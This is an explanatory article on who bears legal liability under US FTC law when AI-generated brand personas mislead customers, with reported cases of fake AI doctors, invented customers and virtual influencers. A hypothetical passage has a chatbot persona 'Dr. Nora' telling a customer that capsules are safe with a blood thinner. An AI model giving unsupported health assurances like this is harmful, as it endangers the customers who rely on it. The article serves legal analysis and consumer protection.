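# Who Is Responsible When an AI-Generated Brand Persona Misleads Customers

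## AI brand personas and the law of deceptive advertising

An AI brand persona is an invented character that promotes a product or speaks for a company, with a face, voice or words generated by AI. Some have a name, a backstory and a large Instagram following. Others appear for a few seconds in an advertisement as a satisfied customer, or greet shoppers in an online store's chat window. Advertisers used invented characters long before AI, but lifelike ones took a lot of work. *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) describes how studios first built these characters in 3D modelling software and rendered them frame by frame. Most operators now adapt a generative image model to a set of reference pictures and get the same face across hundreds of posts.

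An AI brand persona can tell customers false things. Nobody can sue or fine it, so some person or firm behind it must be legally responsible. In the United States, the starting point is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, uses Section 5 against deceptive advertising in every medium.

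### Three kinds of persona

For the purpose of deciding who is responsible, the most useful way to sort personas is by who chooses their words.

People write or approve each of a scripted character's lines before the public sees it. Virtual influencers, which are invented characters with their own social media accounts and followings, typically work this way. Rijo describes a production process that begins with a written brief giving the character's name, age, city, niche (such as fitness) and life story. Rijo also says the characters appeal to sponsors partly because they can't embarrass a sponsor with an off-script remark.

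A generated "customer" or "expert" in a short video has no account and no history. Someone types a script into a video tool, which generates a character to deliver it. The script may come from the brand, its agency, or a reseller the brand has had no contact with. The character may appear only once, and all of its authority comes from the role it plays in the video.

A conversational persona writes its replies to customers with a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The business chooses the persona's name, manner and standing instructions but not the wording of its replies, and usually no employee reads a reply before the customer does. Because there is no script, the sponsor loses its protection against off-script remarks.

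Rijo notes that language models may already draft captions and direct-message replies for virtual influencers. The same persona can therefore be scripted in its public posts and conversational in its direct messages.

### Dr. Nora and the parties behind her

An invented example helps distinguish the parties. A supplement brand sells a capsule for sore joints and hires an advertising agency. The agency uses a commercial AI tool to generate "Dr. Nora", a fictional woman of about fifty in a white coat, who says in a video that the capsules cured her joint pain. The agency opens a social media account in her name and runs it. Other sellers repost the video with links to the product. Some months later, the brand adds Dr. Nora's name and face to the chat window on its website, where a language model answers customers' questions as Dr. Nora.

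Six parties stand behind her:

- The advertiser is the supplement brand, which sells the product and pays for the campaign.
- The agency devised the character and produced the clip. Agencies, public relations firms and similar businesses between advertiser and audience are intermediaries.
- The persona operator owns the persona and decides what it publishes. At first that is the agency; in the chat window it is the brand.
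- Affiliate sellers repost the clip and earn a commission on purchases made through their links.
- The AI tool maker supplied the software that generated the face and voice. A different company may supply the language model behind the chat.
- The platform is the social network that carries the posts.

One firm can hold several of these roles. A brand that makes its persona in-house is both advertiser and operator, and an affiliate working alone with a video subscription can be operator, producer and seller.

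Section 5, in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, empowers the FTC to act against "persons, partnerships, or corporations", which do not include an AI persona like Dr. Nora. It exempts banks, airlines and some other businesses that answer to different regulators, so an airline's chat persona would raise similar questions before another agency.

### What counts as deception

Section 5 makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce unlawful without defining deception. The working definition comes from the *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to Congress in which the FTC (1983) summarized decades of agency and court decisions. Two commissioners dissented, but the agency still cites the definition. Under that definition, a seller deceives if something it says, leaves out or does is likely to mislead consumers who are behaving reasonably in their situation. The misleading point must also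 be material, meaning it is likely to affect what the consumer does about the product.

An advertiser can make a claim without stating it. In an example from the FTC's advice for small businesses, an advertiser who says a mouthwash kills the germs that cause colds also implies that it prevents colds, and needs proof of both claims. A white coat and the title "Dr." also imply claims. Officials judge the overall impression rather than each phrase alone, and they can treat omitting a fact as deceptive if the omission makes the rest of the message misleading. They don't have to find a customer who was fooled, since the test is whether the message is likely to mislead.

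Under the reasonable consumer standard, an advertiser isn't responsible for every foolish reading of its message. In the FTC's example, a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker who sells it under that name doesn't legally deceive them. However, a reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough for deception. When a seller targets a particular group, such as the elderly or the terminally ill, the test is how an ordinary member of that group would take the message. If the supplement brand's audience is older people in pain, and a good number of them took Dr. Nora for a physician, the brand couldn't defend itself by showing that most viewers under thirty recognized her as synthetic.

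The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are claims about health, safety, cost or whether a product works. Once it finds a claim material, it treats injury as likely because it reasons that people would have chosen differently without the deception. Most of what Dr. Nora says on camera is therefore presumed material. The claim that she is a real person is a harder case, because a viewer might want the capsules just as much after learning that her face was synthetic.

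### Why intent does not matter, and where knowledge does

The FTC doesn't have to prove that anybody meant to deceive. In *Regina Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld an FTC order against a maker of floor polishers and vacuum cleaners. Regina gave retailers "suggested list prices" that it knew most of them did not charge. Retailers printed the list price beside their own lower price, and shoppers could believe they had found a bargain. The court wrote that proof of an intention to deceive was unnecessary because the Act exists to protect the public, not to punish wrongdoers. It also held that the possibility of deception was enough, while the FTC's 1983 definition requires that deception be likely.

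Liability under Section 5 of the FTC Act doesn't depend on intent to deceive, so a brand whose AI persona misleads a customer can't defend itself by arguing that no human wrote the misleading sentence.

The FTC can collect civil penalties for breach of one of its rules only if it shows that the violator knew the conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances implied this knowledge. Advertising agencies and other intermediaries may be liable for deceptive endorsements when they know or should know that the claims in them are deceptive. Intent can also count against an advertiser, because the FTC presumes that a reading of a claim is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it.

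In July 2026 the FTC requested comment on a draft policy statement about the accuracy of AI systems. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's summary, wrong answers that come from real technical limits would not violate Section 5 on their own, but overstating a system's accuracy could still be deceptive. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) describes the draft as aimed at AI companies that distort a system's outputs toward undisclosed aims. It would be a stretch to read the draft as permitting a supplement seller's chat persona to make up a health benefit, because the seller needs evidence for its health claims no matter how they are generated.

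### Endorsement, material connection and substantiation

That duty to hold evidence is called substantiation. An advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before the advertisement runs. Under the legal theory the FTC set out in a note to its 1983 statement, a factual claim also implies that the advertiser has grounds for it. A brand with no grounds has therefore misled its customers even if the capsule later turns out to work. The amount of evidence required depends on the claim. Where an advertisement cites a level of proof ("tests prove", "doctors recommend"), the FTC expects at least that level. Health claims usually need scientific evidence that qualified people have evaluated, and letters from happy customers are not enough.

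The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides, define an endorsement as an advertising message that people are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser need only "appear to be" an individual, so the definition includes people who do not exist.

Much advertising does not count as an endorsement under the Guides. In one of their examples, an announcer whom viewers know only as the drug company's spokesperson praises a pain remedy. This is not an endorsement because the announcer is speaking for the company. An obviously fictional scene of two shoppers discussing detergent is not an endorsement either. Dr. Nora is different because she claims an experience and an opinion of her own. If the brand had named its chat window "Customer Assistant" and limited it to product facts,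 the chat window would look much more like the announcer. The brand would still need the same proof that the capsules work, but it would not be relying on the credibility of a doctor who says she has tried them.

A material connection is a tie between endorser and seller, such as payment, ownership or family, that could change how much weight people give the endorsement. The seller and endorser must disclose it when a significant minority of the audience wouldn't expect it. Expectations vary with the setting, as in the FTC's example of a physician who praises an anti-snoring product. Television viewers will assume the advertiser paid the doctor to appear, but not that the doctor owns part of the company. People who see the same praise on the doctor's social media account may assume it is an independent professional opinion. The concept is an odd fit for an invented endorser like Dr. Nora,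 who has no interests that a payment could sway. Her tie to the seller is still closer than payment could make it, because the seller's agency wrote her opinions.

### Guide, rule and statute

Three kinds of legal text come up throughout this subject, and they carry very different weight.

| | Statute | Rule | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Consumer Review Rule, on fake reviews and testimonials | Endorsement Guides |
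| Author | Congress | The FTC, using power from Congress | The FTC |
| Binding on businesses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Usual consequence of a breach | An order to stop, with penalties if the firm then disobeys the order | Civil penalties for each knowing violation, and compensation to consumers whatever the firm knew | None by itself; the FTC must prove a breach of the statute |

FTC staff acknowledge in their guidance that the Endorsement Guides don't have the force of law. The Guides explain how the agency interprets Section 5, so they are a good indication of what it will pursue. A court could in principle interpret the statute differently.

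Making a rule is slower. The FTC (2025) explains in an overview of its powers that it must first have reason to believe the practice is prevalent and must give interested parties the chance of a hearing. Once the rule is in place, it can seek penalties for a first offence. Under Section 5 alone, a first offence normally ends in an order, and the FTC gives a penalty figure of $53,088 per day per advertisement for breaking one. Without making a rule, the FTC can also seek penalties from a company that knowingly engages in a practice after receiving notice that the FTC has ruled it deceptive in a litigated case.

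### Five falsehoods in one clip

Dr. Nora's message contains at least five separate claims, each of which can be true or false regardless of the others.

The clip implies that a real woman is talking. Taken alone, this is the weakest ground for a deception case because, as explained above, somebody would have to show that it affects what people buy.

If an agency presents an AI-generated persona as a doctor, the claim is as false as it would be if the agency had hired an actress and passed her off as a physician. The FTC treats an opinion as actionable when it misrepresents the qualifications of the person who holds it. It also generally regards expert opinion as a statement of fact, because people are entitled to rely on it.

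If an AI brand persona says she used a capsule and it cured her, the claim is false no matter how well the capsule works or what clinical trials show. InfoLawGroup's *Virtual Influencers Are Now Officially Regulated Endorsers* advises advertisers to avoid even implying that a virtual influencer has personal experience, since it cannot have any.

The claim that the capsules work is the only one of the five that might be true, and the only one that depends on laboratory evidence. The brand would need the same evidence if it printed the claim on the bottle without showing a doctor.

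Viewers who come across the AI persona's account may think an independent physician is recommending the capsules. Affiliates who repost the clip without mentioning their commission add an undisclosed interest of their own.

The parties know different things. The agency knows that Dr. Nora doesn't exist and that no joint was cured, but may have taken the brand's word that the capsules work. The brand knows what trials it has or hasn't run. An affiliate who found the clip in a feed might sincerely believe it, and the company that made the video tool may never have seen the script. If a customer then asks the Dr. Nora chatbot whether the capsules are safe with a blood thinner and it says yes, nobody at any of these firms wrote or read that answer.

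## What synthetic endorsers have done so far

The best-documented AI brand personas work from scripts, so somebody chose the false words before the public heard them, though it is often hard to establish who. Most of the evidence comes from journalists and fact-checkers who reviewed advertisements by hand, and some comes from court filings in which one side describes the other. Courts and regulators have ruled on very little of it.

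### Openly artificial celebrities

The early virtual influencers Lil Miquela and Shudu are the mildest cases, because their makers eventually said what they were.

Lil Miquela appeared on Instagram in 2016 as a freckled nineteen-year-old from California who made music and wore designer clothes. Brud, a Los Angeles start-up, ran the account and for two years let followers argue over whether she was a person. In April 2018 a character named Bermuda seemed to hijack the account and demanded that Miquela tell the truth, and Miquela said she was a robot. Brud had created Bermuda too, so the confession was a publicity stunt. Prada had already worked with Miquela by then, and Calvin Klein and Samsung followed in 2019.

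Later arguments about Miquela concerned experiences she couldn't have had. Calvin Klein apologized for an advertisement in which the model Bella Hadid kissed her, after viewers accused the brand of using a same-sex kiss as bait. In December 2019, Miquela said in a video that a stranger had sexually assaulted her in a ride-share car. Survivors of real assaults were among those who objected. The video didn't advertise a product, but it built sympathy for a character whose owner earned money from sponsors. Dapper Labs, a blockchain company, bought her owner, Brud, in 2021. A BMW campaign in 2023 made her artificiality part of its story.

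The British photographer Cameron-James Wilson created Shudu, a dark-skinned fashion model, and started posting 3D-rendered pictures of her in 2017. Many people thought she was a real model. In early 2018 Rihanna's cosmetics brand, Fenty Beauty, reposted a picture of Shudu wearing one of its lipsticks, and Wilson acknowledged soon afterwards that she was digital. Balmain cast her in a campaign later that year. The writer Lauren Michele Jackson and other critics objected that a white man was profiting from an image of Black womanhood while real Black models struggled for work.

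As a cosmetics photograph, the lipstick picture also suggested how the product looks on skin. Shudu has no skin, and admitting that she was digital doesn't fully solve that problem. The disputes over the two characters led to no known enforcement case.

Wilson now runs The Diigitals, an agency that represents only virtual models, and criticizes newer entrants to the business. In The Star's *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, he says early adopters have found many ways to make money with AI, but "most of them seem to be deceptive ways."

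### Invented customers

An invented customer needs only a plausible face and a story about the product, not fame or a following. *Ulovligt på flere niveauer* ("Illegal on several levels"; Juul, 2026), a November report for the Danish fact-checking outlet TjekDet, describes Facebook advertisements in which happy, AI-generated customers recommend a company's services and tell fictional stories. TjekDet was used to seeing such advertisements from foreign scam operations, but was now finding them from legitimate Danish companies too.

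TjekDet showed three examples to the Danish Consumer Council, Forbrugerrådet Tænk, which considered all three misleading and illegal. The council is an advocacy organization, so its view is an informed opinion, not a ruling. The companies said in their defense that outside agencies had produced and distributed the advertisements. That may explain how a respectable firm came to publish a fictional testimonial, but the firm's services were still being advertised with it.

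The Guardian investigated invented customers in June 2026 and also reported on non-disclosure agreements for creators. These agreements can make responsibility harder to trace, since a creator who has signed one can't easily reveal who ordered a testimonial.

According to 15min's *Kas atsako už reklamos pažadus, kai juos skelbia DI sukurtas žmogus?* ("Who answers for advertising promises when an AI-created person makes them?"), Lithuanian media began looking into whether advertisements for products from Kilo, a group that invests in wellness technology, may have presented AI-generated people as real. No regulator or court has published a finding that Kilo did so.

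Some advertisements rely more on emotion than on testimony. In *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products*, Harrison Dupré (2026) described TikTok marketing that used synthetic images of weeping women. The products included AI companions, "wellness" services and apps for tracking GLP-1 drugs, the class of weight-loss medicines that includes Wegovy. Such an advertisement may contain no factual claim about the app, which would leave a regulator little to test beyond the suggestion that the woman is real and suffering.

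Melanskia, an AI-generated Amish woman with more than 300,000 Instagram followers, is the persona most clearly traceable to a seller. She bakes bread, milks cows and warns people about store-bought food. She also recommends Modern Antidote, a drink mix that costs just under $50 a jar and supposedly clears "industrial waste" from the liver. The Star identifies the brand's owner as Josemaria Silvestrini, a 28-year-old running the company from Shanghai while finishing a master's degree. More than three dozen independent creators, not Silvestrini, make the videos and post them through what look like personal accounts.

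When the article appeared in March 2026, nothing on Melanskia's account disclosed that she was AI-generated. One puzzled commenter had thought the Amish weren't allowed to use electricity. Silvestrini spoke openly to the reporter about using avatars, but people who saw only the account were not told. He said he knew about New York's law on disclosing synthetic performers, then due to take effect in June, and was working with lawyers to comply.

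A label would not fix the more serious problem, which is that Silvestrini is making a health claim before substantiating it. He says the product affects microplastics in the body and plans to pay for a clinical study once he can afford one. Some Amazon reviewers said the mix made them feel better, and one called it an "AI SCAM".

Timothy Caulfield, a health law researcher at the University of Alberta, told the same reporter that brands can now cheaply try out a huge variety of avatars until one works. Another avatar in the article is a Buddhist monk with an English accent who supposedly lives in Tibet. The monk promotes fiber supplements and soursop bitters on an account with 125,000 followers, run by a self-described "hustler" in Miami. That account had no AI label either.

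### Invented doctors and healers

A doctor's recommendation carries more weight than a customer's, and AI can generate one just as easily. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* dates the first of many reports on AI-generated doctors to March 2025, when Rolling Stone wrote about them selling unproven supplements.

The New York Times published a broader investigation in July 2026, based on hundreds of social media advertisements. According to the summary in *The Council for Responsible Nutrition Responds to NYT's AI Wellness Influencer Investigation* (McEvoy, 2026), the avatars resembled physicians and practitioners of traditional Eastern medicine and displayed fabricated credentials in fabricated offices. Many of the advertisements used American flags and suburban settings, apparently to feel familiar. One claimed that an herbal supplement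 treated kidney disease better than medication, and a patient who believed it might stop taking a drug they need.

The people behind the avatars were mostly out of reach. McEvoy relays the Times's observation that anonymous limited liability companies run many of these online-only brands. The Times also noted, correctly, that no federal law limits the use of simulated people in advertising, but Section 5 already covers false credentials and unsupported claims of cures. The Times said the same advertisements would be illegal on American television and much easier to police there.

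EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads* reports that many of the misleading claims targeted older women. TikTok told the Times that it removes ads with false health claims, and Meta said it labels AI-generated ads. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a supplement trade group, replied that fake experts and illegal disease claims break existing law and that AI had only made old tactics easier. It asked for stronger enforcement and a mandatory federal register of supplements. The group has an interest in distinguishing its members from the worst sellers, but its reading of the law is hard to fault.

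The Times profiled Pamela Wundrow, a 71-year-old with an autoimmune condition. She bought a moringa supplement called Rosabella after seeing it promoted on Facebook, and later learned that some of the pills were contaminated. EMARKETER adds that her health worsened while she was taking it. Her experience shows that these advertisements can persuade vulnerable people to buy, but not that a fake endorser made her health worse, because contamination is a manufacturing failure and a real doctor could have recommended the same batch.

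The Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita.es has found similar characters on Instagram. Its *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026) traced a network of "doctors", usually in a white coat and stethoscope, with more than 3.6 million followers between them. Of these accounts, 96% were less than a year old, and their videos had more than 397 million views. Maldita.es notes that Spain's penal code punishes people who practice medicine without the degree, and punishes them more severely if they publicly claim to be doctors. Saying that the character made the claim would be a weak defense for an account operator who wrote the script.

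Rasmussen (2026), in *Falske læger på YouTube står bag 100.000 vildledende videoer* ("Fake doctors on YouTube are behind 100,000 misleading videos"), describes "Sofie Larsen", an AI-generated physician who advises older men on enlarged prostates but sells nothing. Her 21 videos circulated on YouTube for about half a year. Some of the other AI doctors Rasmussen describes also only give advice, while others try to sell viewers medicine. Bad advice can hurt people in either case, but advertising law is much harder to apply to a channel that promotes no product.

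### The lawsuit over Rosabella's "doctors"

In February 2026, Humann, which sells a beetroot supplement called SuperBeets, sued its competitor Ambrosia Brands, which owns Rosabella. The lawsuit deals directly with AI-generated doctors. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes the allegations and adds considerable reporting of its own.

Humann alleges that Ambrosia directed and influenced the creation of hundreds of TikTok videos that exaggerated what Rosabella's beetroot products do. Humann says all or nearly all of the "doctors" in them were fictitious. It also alleges that Ambrosia coached creators in a private channel on the chat service Discord, and that creators earned a commission when viewers bought through their links. Humann objects on commercial grounds, arguing that false claims about one beetroot product damage public confidence in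 the others.

Ambrosia argues in its court filings that Humann has alleged no facts that plausibly show Ambrosia "induced or materially contributed to" what third parties did. 404 Media thought it unclear whether a competitor could win such a case. As of early December 2026, no ruling had been reported, so Humann's account remains one side's version.

Some of the evidence is independent of the lawsuit because the people involved posted it online. Harry Chang, a creator from New Zealand, explained in a YouTube video how he made a Rosabella advertisement about a "Nigerian SECRET" for a clean liver. He copied a script from another account and changed it to say that people in Africa or Asia had long used the remedy. He generated one Black woman with Google's Veo 3 and another with the tool HeyGen, and picked a voice named "Latisha 1" from a list he had made in the voice generator ElevenLabs.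 The advertisement got 1.3 million views on TikTok, and Chang claimed in the title of his YouTube video that it earned him $67,420. In another video, he recommended older-looking avatars for health products because viewers find them wise and credible.

Luca Washenko, whom 404 Media identifies as Rosabella's founder, called Chang onto the stage at a meetup for creators and gave him a Rolex. A man in a recruitment video boasted of paying creators more than $400,000 in a month. A business that 404 Media links to Washenko and Rosabella advertised for a video editor who could make ten AI videos a day from "preset scripts and styles". Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it didn't use AI-generated accounts to promote its products.

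This is strong evidence that the company wanted AI advertising and paid well for it, but weaker evidence on the point Ambrosia disputes. The job listing asks for "compliant" content and, as quoted, doesn't mention doctors. A watch for a top seller doesn't prove that anyone at the company approved a particular script. The Discord messages could settle the question if a court can examine them.

The Star reports that TikTok had tagged some Rosabella videos as AI-generated but not others, such as one in which an older woman praised moringa's "age reversing secrets". A set of unlabeled Spanish-language posts featured naturopaths and nutritionists who had different faces but the same voice.

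The official action against Rosabella so far concerns the product. In February 2026, federal health agencies issued recall notices for its moringa capsules after linking them to an outbreak of drug-resistant salmonella that hospitalized several people.

### Medvi's patients, doctors and warning letter

Medvi sells weight-loss and erectile dysfunction drugs online and leaves the prescribing and dispensing to partner companies. Its founder, Matthew Gallagher, told the New York Times that he had built it with ChatGPT, Midjourney and other AI tools. In a profile published on April 2, 2026, the Times reported that Medvi had sales of $401 million in 2025 with a staff of two, Gallagher and his brother. Within days, other reporters were asking how the company had found its customers.

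The invented patients came first. In May 2025 Futurism, a technology news site, found that Medvi's website showed weight-loss photographs that had circulated online for years, with the faces altered by AI. Gallagher later acknowledged this to the Times, which reported that he had since switched to photographs of real customers. *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam*, a scathing Techdirt commentary, cites a later Futurism report that casts doubt on that switch. In March 2026 a Medvi site was again showing "Melissa C", "Sandra K" and "Michael P" with the pounds each had supposedly lost. The pictures now showed different people under the same names, and Sandra's fingers merged with her phone.

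The doctors appeared mainly in Facebook ads. In *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, Buntz (2026) reports searching Meta's public ad library for "medvi" on April 3 and getting more than 5,000 active results, many under the names of apparently fabricated physicians. The page for "Dr. Robert Whitworth" listed its category as "Entertainment website" and its address as a Montana street that doesn't seem to exist. Another advertiser used the name "Professor Albust Dongledore". Several personas recited identical scripts. Business Insider, which published its own investigation the same day, traced one "Dr." page to an Angolan phone number and found that it had previously been a gospel musician's page.

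Gallagher told Business Insider that perhaps 30% of Medvi's advertising came through affiliates. He said company policy was to disclose AI portrayals of doctors or not use them, and that Medvi worked to take down affiliate advertisements that broke it. After Business Insider raised the issue, the number of active advertisements fell to about 2,800. The drop suggests that someone could remove many of them quickly, but it doesn't show who had placed them.

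Medvi warned in fine print at the bottom of its website that people in its advertisements "may be actors or AI portraying doctors" and were not licensed professionals. Someone watching "Dr. Whitworth" on Facebook would have had to click through to the site and scroll to the end to learn this. The disclaimer is also hard to reconcile with Medvi's April 8 statement that it had only "recently become aware" of advertisements with possibly AI-generated practitioners. Buntz notes that Gallagher had defended the doctor images five days earlier, comparing them to stock photographs.

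The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, has also written to Medvi, but about its claims for compounded drugs, which are versions that a pharmacy mixes itself. Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding* reports that the agency sent 30 warning letters to telehealth companies on February 20, 2026, over false or misleading claims about such drugs. Moon, Alkire and Close list Medvi among the recipients. According to Buntz, the FDA objected that Medvi's website falsely suggested the company compounded the drugs itself, and that phrases such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®" implied FDA approval or evaluation. Buntz does not include the invented doctors among the violations, so the letter can't be cited as an official finding about them.

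Medvi answered that it had never received a letter and that the website belonged to an affiliate marketing agency. The FDA had addressed the letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi".

Private lawsuits don't resolve the matter of the doctors either. In *James v. Medvi LLC*, filed in California in March 2026, the plaintiff accuses the company of benefiting from affiliates' deceptive spam emails and seeks $1,000 per email. In an earlier class action over tirzepatide pills, the plaintiff calls the pills worthless and identifies Medvi as the storefront but does not sue it. Both cases were unresolved in the latest reports, from April 2026.

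### Copies of real doctors

Some sellers copy a real doctor, creating what lawyers call a digital replica. Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025) describes a video of David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of children's public health at the University of Liverpool. Somebody had altered conference footage of him so that he appeared to discuss "thermometer leg", a supposed symptom of menopause, and recommend a probiotic from the US company Wellness Nest. He has no expertise in menopause. The video drew more than 365,000 views.

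Taylor-Robinson learned of the videos when a colleague emailed him. His university complained to TikTok, which at first found no violation. After he and his children reported them, TikTok limited the videos' reach but left them up. It banned the account only after Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, got in touch. TikTok blamed the delay on a moderation error.

Wellness Nest said the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it. The company does pay affiliates, and some links on accounts posting deepfakes contained what looked like referral codes. Full Fact couldn't confirm that the codes belonged to the affiliate program, and Wellness Nest didn't say whether they had produced any sales.

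The seller is in much the same position as Medvi or Ambrosia, but the victim is in a different one. A real professor has colleagues who recognize him, a university press office, and a personal grievance that a platform or newspaper can verify. "Dr. Robert Whitworth" is invented, so nobody will complain that he has been misrepresented. An invented doctor is therefore safer for a dishonest seller, since complaints have to come from customers, competitors or reporters.

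### How far the cases generalize

In most of the commercial cases, the company selling the product was at least one step removed from whoever made the persona. The Danish firms pointed to agencies, Medvi to affiliates and Ambrosia to third parties, while Silvestrini openly relied on outside creators. Whether that distance protects a seller legally depends on agency and control. Commissions let a company benefit from a persona's sales without writing its script. After a persona was exposed, its advertisements or accounts usually disappeared, but responsibility has seldom been established.

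No one knows how common the practice is. The published figures measure different things: the Times counted advertisements, Maldita.es counted accounts and followers, and Rasmussen counted videos. Buntz's 5,000 results included every active advertisement that matched "medvi", even those without a fake doctor. A single script can also produce dozens of advertisements, so a large count may come from a few operators. None of these investigations measured what share of the people in a random sample of advertising were invented.

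The cases are also a skewed selection. Reporters looked in health marketing, where false claims are most dangerous and fakes were already turning up, so the cases are weak evidence about invented customers for mattresses or accounting software. The selection also favors careless fakes, because misspellings and melted fingers give an advertisement away, while a competent fake with a plausible name may never attract attention. The Star cites a February 2026 study in the *British Journal of Psychology* which found that people overestimate their ability to recognize AI-generated faces, so viewers' complaints are a poor guide to what they have missed.

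The numbers are still too large to reflect only a few isolated pranks. By December 2025, 35 attorneys general had seen enough AI-generated before-and-after photographs in weight-loss advertising to write jointly to Meta about them, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Bipartisan Coalition Urging Meta to Crack Down* (2025). A real estimate would require a random sample of ads from a platform's library and a way to check whether each endorser exists. That check would be difficult without the advertisers' cooperation.

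## The view that the advertiser and its agents answer for every claim

The simplest view is that an AI brand persona is a way to advertise, like a billboard or a jingle. Whoever advertises through it is responsible for the claims the public hears. On this view, legislators don't need to add new laws, because a false script misleads people in the same way whether an actress or a video tool delivers it.

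The best evidence for this view comes from a case that didn't involve AI. Between 2006 and 2015 Marketing Architects, an advertising agency in Minnesota, made radio advertisements for diet pills sold by its client Direct Alternatives. In the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2018), the FTC and the State of Maine alleged that the agency had invented the customers in these advertisements and their results. "Stacey Howard" said she had lost "a ton of weight" with a pill called AF Plus. "Jill Moore" had been tired of being fat until she found Final Trim. An advertisement for a third product featured four happy customers named Paula, Vickie, Darlene and Maggie. The agency also scripted an automated voice system that told listeners the pill "even works while you sleep" when they phoned to order.

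The regulators brought the case without a special theory of fictional people. They first sued the client, which agreed in 2016 to a judgment of about $16.4 million but could pay only a small part of it. They then sued the agency, Marketing Architects, which paid $2 million and accepted a ban on phony consumer testimonials, according to *Ad Agency Pays FTC $2M in Record Deal*, a summary by the law firm Manatt. The agency told the Star Tribune that it disagreed with the legal allegations but thought settling was the best way forward, so no court ruled on them.

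If Stacey Howard had been a generated face on TikTok, every step of that case could have gone the same way.

### How invented endorsers came into the Guides

It used to be less clear how the Endorsement Guides applied to a computer-generated celebrity with a following of its own. In *TINA Calls on FTC to Address Virtual Influencers*, the consumer group Truth in Advertising pointed out that the guides did not contain the term "virtual influencer". In *Does the FTC's Recent Influencer Guidance Address Robots?* (2019), the law firm Crowell & Moring asked whether the character's or its creators' experience with a product should count, and what a material connection would mean for a sponsored pug. The firm thought the existing guidance did make clear that the material connection that matters is between the seller and the people who control the character. The FTC itself had said very little, though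 a spokesperson had told CNNMoney that advertisers should make sure people could identify computer-generated influencers' posts as advertising.

The FTC began reviewing the Guides in February 2020 and in 2022 proposed expanding the definition of an endorser to include anything that appears to be an individual, group or institution. The FTC said in its announcement that this would cover virtual influencers, which it described as computer-generated fictional characters.

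The final version took effect on July 26, 2023. The FTC responded to comments on the draft in the notice that introduced it, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023). Two commenters welcomed the new definition. Another wanted express language or an example confirming that it applied to virtual endorsers. A fourth called the wording ambiguous and said the FTC should refer to virtual influencers explicitly if that was all it meant. The FTC did not consider the wording ambiguous and wanted it to cover more than virtual influencers, including the writers of fake reviews and nonexistent organizations that purport to give endorsements. It added a sentence to confirm that fake positive reviews are endorsements.

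This wording defines an endorser by what the audience perceives, so an operator can't argue that there was no endorsement because there was no endorser. Chambers' *Advertising and Marketing 2025* (2025), a guide for practitioners, says the FTC emphasized that synthetic characters must meet the same standards of truthfulness and disclosure as real people. That is a fair inference, but the FTC wrote only a few sentences to explain the definition, and they don't explain how somebody who doesn't exist can hold an honest opinion.

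In the closest example in the Guides, a manufacturer sends a year's worth of dog food coupons to the owner of a "dog influencer" and asks the owner to feature the brand in the dog's feed. The FTC treats any resulting posts as endorsements because the owner could have chosen not to endorse the product. Its reasoning does not depend on the dog's opinion of the brand. A persona operator is in much the same position as the dog's owner, although a persona, unlike the dog, cannot use the product.

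### What an invented endorser cannot supply

Under § 255.1(a) of the Guides, an endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinions, findings, beliefs or experience. If an advertisement represents that the endorser uses the product, the endorser must have been a genuine user when the endorsement was given, and the advertiser may keep running the advertisement only while it has good reason to believe the endorser still is one. An AI persona cannot use a product, so any claim that it does fails these tests.

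The FTC gives a very similar example in which a maker of diet shakes procures a fake review saying "I lost 50 pounds". The review is deceptive because no genuine user wrote it and it reflects nobody's honest experience. The manufacturer also needs scientific evidence that the shakes can cause people to lose 50 pounds.

A scripted endorsement can still be honest. FTC staff tell brands that they may hire several influencers to post the same pre-written text, as long as it is true of each one. But when an agency gives the text to an invented customer, there is no real person it could be true of.

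A generated face attached to a real customer's words is a harder case. Under § 255.1(g), showing someone other than the actual endorser is deceptive if the picture misrepresents a material attribute of the endorser. The FTC's example is an acne treatment whose accurate testimonials appear beside stock photographs of people with near-perfect skin. By that test, a generated face beside a true review of accounting software might not be deceptive. But under § 255.2(c), advertisements that present people as "actual consumers" should use actual consumers in both the audio and the video, or clearly disclose that they haven't. A cautious brand would therefore disclose the substitution even when the face is irrelevant to the product.

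Testimonials also suggest what other buyers can expect. The FTC presumes that a customer's account of a key benefit will come across as typical, so the advertiser needs evidence that it is. In one example, three homeowners say a heat pump cut their monthly bills by $100, $125 and $150, when fewer than 20% of buyers save even $100. The FTC tested disclaimers such as "Results not typical" and found that they did not adequately change what people took from the advertisements, so the advertiser should state what buyers generally save. It should also avoid misleading averages, such as a mean weight loss of 15 pounds among diet shake users when a few very large losses have pulled the mean well above the median of 8.

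An advertiser that discloses the typical result still needs evidence for an invented one. In another example, an advertiser truthfully states that its product lowers cholesterol by an average of 15%, but the people in the advertisement report drops of 120 and 130 points. The advertiser still needs evidence that the product can produce those specific drops, which it may not have if a copywriter made up the numbers.

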